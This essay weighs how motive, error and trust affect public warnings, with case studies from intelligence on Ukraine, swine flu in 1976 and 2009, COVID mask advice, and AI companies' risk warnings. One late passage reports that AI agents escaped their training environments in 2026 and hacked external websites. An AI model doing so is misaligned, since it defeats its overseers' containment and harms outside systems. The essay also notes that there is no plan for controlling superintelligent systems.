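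Some listeners brought up Iraq. On 3 February 2022, the State Department's spokesman said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack. Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence and told him, "I remember WMDs in Iraq". Two weeks later, Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged at the UN Security Council that earlier intelligence had proved wrong, but said he had come to prevent a war, not start one. François Heisbourg, a French security expert, later told The Washington Post that American intelligence had a reputation for being open to political manipulation. His remark is direct evidence for the motive and trust links, though from only one observer.

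Russia invaded on 24 February. The allies who had doubted the warning also had reasons unrelated to Iraq. French and German officials could see the Russian troops but doubted that President Vladimir Putin would use them for a full invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, who led the French armed forces, told Le Monde that French analysts had expected the toll of conquering Ukraine to deter Putin. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn some of them without invading. Lee had mentioned Kabul as well as Iraq. Kabul had fallen in August 2021, much sooner than US officials had expected, which was a reason to question their competence rather than their honesty.

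President Volodymyr Zelensky had a different reason to downplay the danger in public. He feared that panic would wreck Ukraine's economy, and later told The Washington Post that openly preparing for war would have cost the country $7 billion a month. His public calm is therefore weak evidence of what he believed.

Comparing countries does not settle how much Iraq affected responses to the warning about Ukraine. Poland and the Baltic states had supported the Iraq war and took the warning seriously, while France and Germany had opposed the war and were more doubtful. One would expect this if Iraq had damaged trust most among the war's critics. But Poland and the Baltic states also had more reason to fear Russia, because Moscow had dominated or ruled them within living memory.

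Declassifying the intelligence did not prevent the invasion or convince every ally beforehand. To protect their sources, officials mostly released conclusions without the evidence behind them, so listeners still had to take much of it on trust. Commercial satellite photographs let anyone check the troop build-up, but not Putin's intentions. If publicity had persuaded Putin to call off the invasion, sceptics would probably have counted the warning as another intelligence failure like Iraq.

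The disclosures gave governments time to prepare. Officials had worked on sanctions for weeks, and the United States, Britain and the European Union announced major ones within days of the invasion. People who had been warned about staged incidents may also have been less likely to believe Russia's claims that Ukraine was the aggressor, although nobody can know how they would have reacted without the warning.

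The invasion did more for American and British credibility than the disclosures had. Burkhard conceded in March that the Americans had been right about the invasion. US officials had misjudged its outcome, though, warning that Kyiv could fall within days.

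## Public health warnings and trust

Error and suspected dishonesty are a little easier to tell apart in some public health episodes than in the warning about Iraq's weapons. In 1976, American officials sincerely warned of a flu pandemic that never came. The World Health Organization (WHO) correctly warned of a pandemic in 2009, but critics accused it of serving drug companies. In early 2020, officials told the public not to wear masks, partly to save supplies for hospitals, though this was a reassurance rather than an alarm.

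### The swine flu programme of 1976

Early in 1976, an unusual flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who directed the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole country before the next winter, arguing that the government could tolerate wasted money better than unnecessary deaths. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced the plan and asked Congress for $135 million.

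Sencer's argument was the cost-loss rule in words, but it counted only money as the cost of a false alarm, leaving out harm from the vaccine and the risk that people would be less likely to believe the next warning. It also gave no probability of a pandemic. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, an inquiry for the next administration, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed the decision from interviews and documents. When David Mathews, Ford's health secretary, asked how likely a pandemic was, officials answered that nobody knew.

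Ford made his announcement the day after he lost a primary to Ronald Reagan, which gave critics reason to suspect that he wanted to look decisive. Neustadt and Fineberg report a different political pressure on Mathews, who thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a 2% or 5% chance had been too small to spend money on. Unlike the people Caviola and colleagues studied, Mathews expected to be blamed for keeping quiet. His motives were mixed, but the warning was not a pretext, since the officials did think a pandemic was possible.

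The programme ran into trouble before anyone was vaccinated. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and Congress had to make the government liable for injuries. To people who judge a claim by what the speaker would lose if it were wrong, a company that won't bear the risk of its own vaccine seems to doubt it, even if its insurers mainly fear lawsuits. In a Gallup poll that August, 93% of Americans had heard of the programme, but only about half planned to take part.

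Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, in under three months, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. In December the government suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Later research put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 cases.

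According to *The Epidemic That Never Was*, Kirkus Reviews' review of a later edition, Neustadt and Fineberg thought anyone might have made the same decisions in the circumstances. They did not call the campaign a fiasco, but they found that specialists had been overconfident in theories based on little evidence and that officials had committed to more than they needed to. The government could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited for a second outbreak before deciding whether to use it. Nobody had agreed in advance what evidence would justify stopping. Neustadt and Fineberg also faulted officials for neglecting the long-term credibility of their institutions, and their closing chapter, *Reflections*, discusses agencies' reputations as a problem for future health secretaries.

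The official summary of the inquiry describes "a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities". This supports the link between false alarms and lost trust, and it shows that a warning can damage credibility even when its motive is not suspect. It is hard to say how much of the loss came from the false alarm, because a vaccine that paralysed people would have damaged trust even if the pandemic had arrived, and the administrative delays also contributed.

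Halting the swine flu vaccine had the clearest effect on protection, and that effect did not depend on anyone disbelieving the warnings. Manufacturers had combined much of the vaccine with protection against an ordinary flu strain that was dangerous to old people, so when the government stopped using the swine flu vaccine, it also withheld protection against the ordinary strain. Joseph Califano writes in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg that, less than two weeks after becoming health secretary, he had to decide whether to release these stocks. He released them for people at high risk.

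### The 2009 pandemic and the drug companies

On 11 June 2009, the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 flu virus, also called swine flu. The virus had spread to many countries, as the WHO's criteria required, but most people who caught it recovered quickly. Researchers later estimated that it killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. The pandemic was real, so the declaration was not strictly a false alarm, but it looked like one to people who took "pandemic" to mean something like the 1918 flu.

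The declaration was worth a lot of money to some vaccine makers, because several governments had signed purchase contracts that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. Critics also noticed that in May 2009 the WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. The WHO replied that severity had never been part of its formal criteria.

A year after the declaration, the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, published an investigation titled *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010). It reported that key scientists advising the WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from the guidance they wrote, which included advice from 2004 on stockpiling antiviral drugs. The WHO had never publicly disclosed these interests.

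On the same day, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly approved a report that accused the WHO and national authorities of wasting public money. *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, noted that the WHO had been rejecting charges of undue industry influence for months.

Chan answered in a letter, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making." *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010) printed the letter's main points. Her denial proves little, but the investigation is also weak evidence about the declaration itself. It showed that advisers had something to gain and that the WHO had not disclosed this, without showing that payments changed anyone's advice. The antiviral guidance was also five years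 old when the pandemic began.

The WHO made the question harder to settle by naming only the chair of the emergency committee that advised Chan. It kept the other members' names secret to shield them from outside influence, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Possible WHO Industry Conflict On Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (2010). The secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking whether those members had conflicts of interest, which gave people a reason to doubt the committee's independence.

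An independent review chaired by Harvey Fineberg faced the same difficulty. Fineberg had investigated the 1976 programme and promised to examine the charges fully, but critics objected that 13 of the 29 reviewers came from the expert body that had managed the pandemic response. In May 2011 the reviewers reported that they had found no evidence of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions, but they criticised it for concealing the committee's membership and for explaining poorly how severe the pandemic was. People who already suspected the WHO could dismiss the finding of no commercial influence because of who the reviewers were.

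Another complaint concerned the WHO's competence and candour, and would apply even if the WHO had no dealings with drug companies. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer told Cohen and Carter that the WHO had no scientific basis for its estimate of 2 billion likely cases, and that the real failure was that "uncertainty was not communicated".

France provides some of the strongest evidence that the 2009 swine flu episode affected what people believed and did. Its government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated less than a tenth of the population. In the national health survey, the share of adults who disapproved of vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010, then fell to about a quarter by 2016. Among people for whom doctors specially recommended the yearly flu vaccine, take-up fell from 60% in the winter of 2009–10 to 52% the following winter and did not recover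 soon afterwards.

These figures fit the trust, belief and action links, and the damage extended to vaccines unrelated to the pandemic. However, they cannot show that a suspected motive caused the damage. Most people had decided about the pandemic vaccine before the BMJ article appeared, although the press had already reported accusations against the industry. French people had also seen a mild disease and an expensive campaign that bypassed their family doctors, and had heard rumours about the vaccine's ingredients.

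Americans' trust in their own agency, the CDC, showed no comparable fall. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports that 61% of Americans in Gallup's polls rated the CDC's work as excellent or good in 2009, and 60% did in 2013. The rating dropped to 50% in 2014, when Ebola reached Texas and infected two nurses after officials had said that American hospitals were ready for it. By 2017 it had risen to 66%. If the Ebola cases caused the drop, reassuring people too firmly hurt the CDC's rating more than warning them of a pandemic that turned out to be mild.

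### The advice against masks in 2020

On 29 February 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to "STOP BUYING MASKS". He wrote that masks were not effective at protecting the general public from the coronavirus, and that a shortage for health workers would put everyone at risk. A week later Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, said on television that "there's no reason to be walking around with a mask". On 3 April, the CDC reversed the advice and recommended cloth face coverings, citing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. In June, Fauci said that the earlier advice had reflected concern about a severe shortage of medical masks.

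The record does not clearly show that officials lied to people for their own good, as many concluded. Adams and Fauci had both mentioned the shortage at the time, so they did not hide that motive. In February there was little evidence that masks protected the public, and many experts doubted in good faith that they did. But the claim that masks did not work for the public was much stronger than the evidence supported, and it fit poorly with the claim that nurses needed them.

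The officials wanted to protect hospital staff and patients, so they were not using the message as leverage for money or votes. This was like a forecaster's well-meant exaggeration, except that the officials played something down. If the cry-wolf effect comes only from false alarms, their message should not have reduced trust, because nobody prepared for a danger that failed to come. But if people lose trust when they learn that a source shaped its message for effect, a reassurance should do as much damage as an alarm.

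Surveys can't isolate the effect of the mask advice. *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC*, from the American health research organisation KFF, reports that trust in the CDC's information fell from 85% at the start of the pandemic to 57% in July 2025. Among Republicans it fell from 90% in March 2020 to 40% in September 2023, while Democrats' trust stayed high until President Trump returned to office. People in both parties had heard the same advice and the same reversal, so if the reversal alone had caused the decline, Democrats' trust should have fallen too. The reversal may still have mattered to people already inclined to distrust the CDC, but school closures, vaccine mandates and Trump's own criticism of federal scientists may have mattered as well.

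Most people followed the new advice despite the reversal. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they wore a mask in shops all or most of the time rose from 65% in June 2020 to 85% in August. Many states and shops required masks by then, so people may have complied without being persuaded.

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 328 British adults to read a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, worded with either certainty or uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. People who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to get vaccinated fell further, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was modest, and it came from a reassuring message rather than a false alarm.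 Participants did not learn why the government had sounded so sure, so the experiment tested the effect of overconfidence, not of motive.

### Admitting a vaccine's drawbacks

Officials who want people to take a vaccine have a reason to say little about its side effects. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested whether this works. They ran preregistered experiments on more than 13,000 people, about half American and half Danish. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read messages that openly described either favourable or unfavourable features.

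Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks increased people's trust in the health authorities but made them less willing to accept the vaccine, which was a real loss when the drawbacks were serious. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. Officials who were vague therefore lost trust they would need later without getting more people vaccinated now.

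In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argued that vague messages make people feel that someone may be misleading them, whereas hesitation about a known side effect rests on a reason that officials can discuss. He also expected openness to preserve trust for the next health crisis. The experiments did not test that prediction, because they measured trust soon after people read a message, not during a later crisis.

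People who refused COVID-19 vaccines give a similar account. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said that what scientists and politicians told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 61% said that key information had been missing, and about 91% blamed communication they could not understand. Their answers suggest that distrust can spread from one warning to others, as it seems to have done in France. But people often explain their views with reasons they thought of later, and a sample of hesitant people can't show how the same messages affected everyone else.

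Expressing more doubt does not always protect trust. In 2025, the CDC replaced a statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one saying that a link could not be ruled out. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans, some of whom read either the old or the new text. Those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and had less trust in the authority behind the text.

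This fits the findings of Petersen and colleagues if openness means matching the strength of a statement to the evidence. A real side effect is worth admitting, but decades of research have found no link between vaccines and autism. An agency can then lose trust by overstating its doubt as well as its confidence. Alternatively, readers may have recognised the new wording as a political change and reacted to that. The experiment compared the texts as a whole, so it can't separate these two explanations.

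### Trust in the CDC and party loyalty

Americans' trust in the CDC has fallen since 2019, first among Republicans and then among Democrats. Positive ratings in Gallup's poll fell from 64% in 2019 to 40% in 2021 because Republicans' ratings dropped from 70% to 16%. After Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025, a drop among Democrats brought the overall figure down to 26% in September 2026.

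Two other surveys show the same reversal. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, polled 2,205 adults in spring 2026, and KFF (2026) polled 1,426 in January 2026.

| Survey | Question about the CDC | Period | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Is its work excellent or good? | 2024 to 2026 | 65% to 20% | 19% to 32% |
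| Harvard and de Beaumont | Do you trust its health recommendations? | 2025 to 2026 | 92% to 34% | 63% to 67% |
| KFF | Do you trust it for vaccine information? | September 2023 to January 2026 | 88% to 55% | 40% to 43% |

These polls therefore largely measure whether people like the government of the day. Supporters of the two parties reacted quite differently to the same agency both during the fall from 2019 to 2021 and in 2025, so a researcher who looked at only one period could put too much blame on the pandemic warnings or on Kennedy's changes. In the Harvard poll, the question about the CDC also followed two explicitly political ones, an order that Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication, said made partisan answers more likely (PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*).

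Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In 2022 and 2023, about 41% of Americans told Gallup that the CDC was doing excellent or good work, while 74% to 78% told Harvard's pollsters that they trusted its recommendations. Many people apparently thought the agency was performing badly but still trusted its advice, so a poor rating is not good evidence that a warning would fail.

Many people doubt the motives behind federal health recommendations. In the Harvard poll, 68% agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced these recommendations too much, and 60% said agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes (de Beaumont Foundation, *Trust in CDC falls*, 2026). In KFF's survey, only 34% were confident that federal health agencies could act without interference from outside interests, and Republicans were less confident than Democrats. These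 answers support the idea that suspected motives reduce trust, but people who had stopped trusting the CDC for partisan reasons would probably agree with most criticisms of it.

Trust also fell in agencies whose leaders had not changed. Between 2025 and 2026, trust in the CDC's recommendations fell by 27 points, trust in state health departments by 14, and trust in local ones by 12. In 2026, 70% still trusted their local department, compared with 50% for the CDC, so some people who distrusted the CDC still had a health agency they trusted.

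Confidence in established vaccines has held up better than trust in the agency that recommends them. In KFF's January survey, 47% trusted the CDC for vaccine information, but 81% were confident that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was safe for children, including at least eight in ten supporters of each party. Only 48% said the same of the COVID-19 vaccine (79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans). People could rely on decades of experience and their own doctors' advice about measles, but they depended much more on officials and politicians for a new disease.

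Behaviour has changed more slowly than trust. The share of American children starting school vaccinated against measles fell from about 95% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25. That drop came before Democrats lost trust in the CDC, and missed appointments during the pandemic and easier exemptions from school rules may explain part of it. The drop matters because measles spreads so easily that preventing outbreaks requires about 95% coverage.

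## AI companies' warnings and what they stood to gain

Critics of the WHO suspected it of serving the companies that made the vaccine. An AI company that warns about its own model is both the adviser and the manufacturer, so a possible gain is easy to see without an investigation. Five warnings make up most of the record from 2019 to September 2026. They provide evidence mainly about the motive link, because critics openly said what they thought the companies wanted, and much less about trust, belief and action.

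| Warning | What the company could gain | What it gave up | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could misuse GPT-2 to mass-produce fake text (OpenAI, 2019) | Publicity, recruits, investment | Nine months' delay in publishing the full model | False alarm about this model |
| AI could cause human extinction (leaders of several companies, 2023) | Influence over new laws | Almost nothing | Unresolved |
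| China could use its companies' models to do harm (OpenAI, 2025) | Fewer competitors, looser copyright rules | Nothing | Unresolved |
| Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws (Anthropic, April 2026) | Publicity, investment | About two months of general sales | Ability confirmed, harm unresolved and possibly averted |
| AI development should slow down (Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026) | Favourable rules, a good name before selling shares | A pause in some of OpenAI's training | Unresolved |

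### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no product to sell, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement, warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI released a much smaller model and withheld the full one. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later co-founded Anthropic.

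OpenAI's researchers called their decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and accepted that others could reproduce the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, used the phrase "too dangerous to release" to describe the press coverage. The researchers did not describe GPT-2 that way.

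OpenAI could gain attention and staff, and its announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, though it might have done so anyway. Withholding the model lost OpenAI some goodwill among researchers, who could not check its claims. The digital rights group EFF criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

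OpenAI then released larger versions in stages while outside researchers tested them. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. By then, more than five other groups had replicated the model. OpenAI released the full model in November, when people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

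The warning about GPT-2 was therefore a false alarm, apparently made in good faith. It probably did not avert an emergency, because OpenAI had found no sign that anyone was misusing the earlier versions and then released the full model with its abilities intact. The broader forecast, that language models would make fake text cheap to produce, came true with later, better models.

People who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf still bring up GPT-2. Anyone who remembers only "too dangerous to release" will think OpenAI made a worse mistake than it did, so hedging a warning gives its source limited protection once other people repeat it.

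### The extinction statement

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computer science's highest award for their work on AI, also signed.

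The executives who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gave up almost nothing, because its single sentence committed them to no policy. The statement could still inform people. Its stated aim was to make widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and a politician who had thought that only a few eccentrics worried about extinction would learn otherwise from the list of names.

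Two months earlier, Elon Musk and others had signed a letter calling for a moratorium on more powerful models. Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that none of the executives who signed it paused their own work. This fits poorly with their stated fear, but a sincere signatory might also have carried on, because a company that pauses alone falls behind without making anyone else safer.

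The extinction warning is unresolved. In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount such predictions because companies kept releasing models and the world had not ended. If he was right, the warning lost credibility without being refuted. But this was his impression, and nobody in the discussion offered a measurement of public belief.

### OpenAI's request about Chinese models

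In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a free model that rivalled the best American ones. In its March proposals for a national AI plan, OpenAI (2025) warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law put users' data at risk.

The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, reported that OpenAI wanted to ban Chinese models across the United States' closest allies, and called this protectionism presented as a defence of democracy. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* quotes somewhat narrower wording, which covers models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". Either version would have removed competitors from valuable markets, and OpenAI gave up nothing by proposing it.

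The company also used the Chinese threat to argue for a legal right to train models on copyrighted work. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI had lobbied for such policies before most people had heard of DeepSeek. This warning comes closest of the five to a pretext, because DeepSeek became famous in January and cannot be the original reason for an older request. It could still be an honest additional reason. Unlike the copyright request, the proposed ban responded to something new.

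Chinese models stayed on the market. The warning remains unresolved because it was about what Beijing could make DeepSeek do, and any manipulation might be hard to detect.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders could test Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities much sooner. In April 2026, while only selected organisations could use the model, it became the first to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). The result supports Anthropic's claim about the model's abilities, but it doesn't show that Mythos could have broken into a well-defended company.

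James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, thought the danger was overstated. Automated tools had searched for software flaws for years, and at least four other countries had hacking abilities close to those of the United States. He also suspected that Anthropic was using grave warnings for publicity, though perhaps sincerely. These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos was unique but weaker reasons to doubt the danger, since flaws that several countries can exploit need more urgent repair. Lewis himself cited estimates that Mythos did in hours what took other tools weeks.

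Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for about two months. It put its first Mythos-class model on public sale on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Meanwhile, its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to a record $965 billion in late May. The Fortune headline announcing the record also mentioned that Mythos was coming soon. Investors may have been paying for the model's abilities, its reputation for danger or the company's growing sales, and the valuation alone can't show which.

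The model's ability to find and exploit flaws is confirmed, but it is still unclear whether the limited release prevented the harm Anthropic feared. Answering that would require knowing which flaws Anthropic's partners repaired and whether attackers would otherwise have found them in time to exploit them.

### Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." More than 100 million people viewed the post within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026,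 had drawn about a million.

Coxon's warning attracted far more attention than earlier ones, though it would probably have attracted less if years of warnings had worn out the public's patience. Three Anthropic safety researchers backed his account, including Evan Hubinger, who added that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the warning jolted some lawmakers who were still away from Washington, as Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.

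This is only weak evidence against the belief link. People can pay attention to a warning without believing it, and many Americans had turned against the industry that year over data centres and electricity bills. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Coxon was also leaving his company, so the response to him does not show how people would treat a warning from the company itself.

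Soon after Coxon's post, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and for independent testing of new models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown. Coxon had wanted a pause, which would have cost the companies more than these measures. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News described the companies as using the post to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

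Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A long pause would be evidence of sincerity, since competitors could catch up, but a short one might put OpenAI at little disadvantage. The earlier record supports Anthropic's reply more than OpenAI's. In July, before Coxon resigned, some of Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist joined more than 1,100 AI company employees in asking the US government to support tools for pacing development.

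The warnings of catastrophe have not been proved right or wrong. Coxon described only what AI could do by 2030, so reaching that year safely would not prove him wrong. Some smaller dangers have already appeared. ABC News reports that in 2026 leading companies' AI agents got out of their training environments and hacked external websites. Those incidents confirm that companies can fail to contain their models, as the warnings of extinction assume, but they do not come close to showing that a model could kill everyone.

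### Danger as a sales pitch

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, describes the sales argument that AI capable of destroying civilisation can surely deal with a customer's emails. Companies that need hundreds of billions of dollars from investors have to appear to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and a warning of extinction makes their product sound that powerful. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* adds that such talk reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told Axios that the warnings were "part fundraising".

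Some of the sharpest criticism of these warnings came from inside the industry. In April, Altman joked on a podcast that saying you had built a bomb and were about to drop it on people was a surprising way to market a product, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology site. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed Amodei's warnings as absurd scaremongering. Both men had financial stakes of their own, which should make their reassurances suspect if such stakes make warnings suspect. Altman led Anthropic's main competitor and had signed the extinction statement himself, and LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

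The Financial Times tried to measure the difference between the two companies by counting words about risk, safety and regulation in official statements, social media posts and articles from the first months of 2026. Digital Today summarised the analysis in June.

| | Anthropic and Amodei | OpenAI and Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Words about risk, safety and regulation, per 1,000 words | 5 | 0.6 |
| Uses of "risk" | 336 | 30 |
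| Uses of "safeguard" | 121 | 33 |
| Uses of "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 |

Anthropic used this language about eight times as often as OpenAI. But a word count doesn't show whether a passage is an alarm or a reassurance, and "safeguard" appears in both. Anthropic also had a practical reason to write "vulnerability", because Mythos finds vulnerabilities. The comparison counts somewhat against the idea that the whole industry sells through fear. OpenAI needed investors just as badly, so it had the same reason to use this language if frightening people reliably attracted them. Fear could still suit Anthropic in particular, since it sells itself as the careful company.

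Alexander replies that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", and the companies' warnings have certainly hurt them. David Sacks complained in March that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", and only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll that month viewed AI positively. When the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models on security grounds in June, LeCun said Amodei had brought it on himself. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that such limits threatened the worldwide sales that the companies' valuations depend on.

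These drawbacks make a deliberate plot less likely, but they don't rule one out. Investors and business customers may reward a frightening message quickly, while voters and regulators take years to punish it. A company could also have misjudged the reaction.

Alexander's other reply is that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, risking $2 million in shares. Alexander also counts Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to speak freely. This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell products, though they could still have timed or worded particular warnings for profit.

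Serazio writes that AI companies' warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", and that the same message can be both alarmist and advertising. He doesn't claim that the companies issued the warnings for that purpose. A warning isn't an instrumental alarm if nobody intended the benefit, but listeners who can see the benefit and not the intention may distrust the source anyway.

### Distraction from present harms

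Kayser-Bril, of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met in New York and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead draw attention to enormous future harms so that existing problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look minor.

The European Union was negotiating its AI Act when the extinction statement appeared. By September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the statement's words and praising the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

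Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint to the Associated Press in September 2026. She said people were talking about extinction again while giving less attention to the AI systems that armed forces already use to kill.

Companies and governments had also lobbied against the Act for ordinary economic reasons, so the order of events in Europe doesn't show that the statement caused the retreat. The Act that passed in 2024 regulates present-day uses such as hiring and places extra duties on the makers of the most capable models. If the executives hoped that talk of extinction would spare them regulation, that part of the plan failed. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked.

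Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction effect directly in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They found that reading about existential risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about individual readers but weaker evidence about legislatures, which have limited time and can pass only a few laws on AI even if their members worry about both kinds of harm.

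### Rules that rivals cannot meet

The charge of regulatory capture rests on the largest companies' ability to pay for audits, lawyers and safety teams that a start-up can't afford. In May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models.

Anthropic's public proposals mostly don't fit this logic. Its framework of June 2026 would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research, and only to models above a high threshold of computing power. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies affected. Anthropic had also supported SB 53, a California safety law, and praised its exemptions for start-ups. Such rules could still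 deter a company about to cross a threshold, but they put most of the burden on the market leaders. OpenAI's 2025 request fits this logic much better because it would have shut competitors out altogether.

Anthropic has also spent money on its position. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Those candidates might later pass laws that suit the company, so the gift isn't burned money in the economists' sense. But a rival group planned to spend $125 million on candidates who wanted lighter regulation, and a company that cared only about avoiding rules could have left the spending to that group.

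Amodei's history is further evidence of his sincerity. Alexander shows that in 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, he already feared an AI arms race and wanted competing organisations to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

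Concerns about safety and competition thus existed together in one company long before it had much to sell. When such a company issues a warning, some of the people behind it may want to prevent a disaster while others want to beat a competitor, so the warning may have no single motive.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A company's lobbying can show its priorities better than its essays do. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic also said governments should be able to block models that might cause a catastrophe. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Many safety advocates thought the bill asked for much less than Anthropic had in June.

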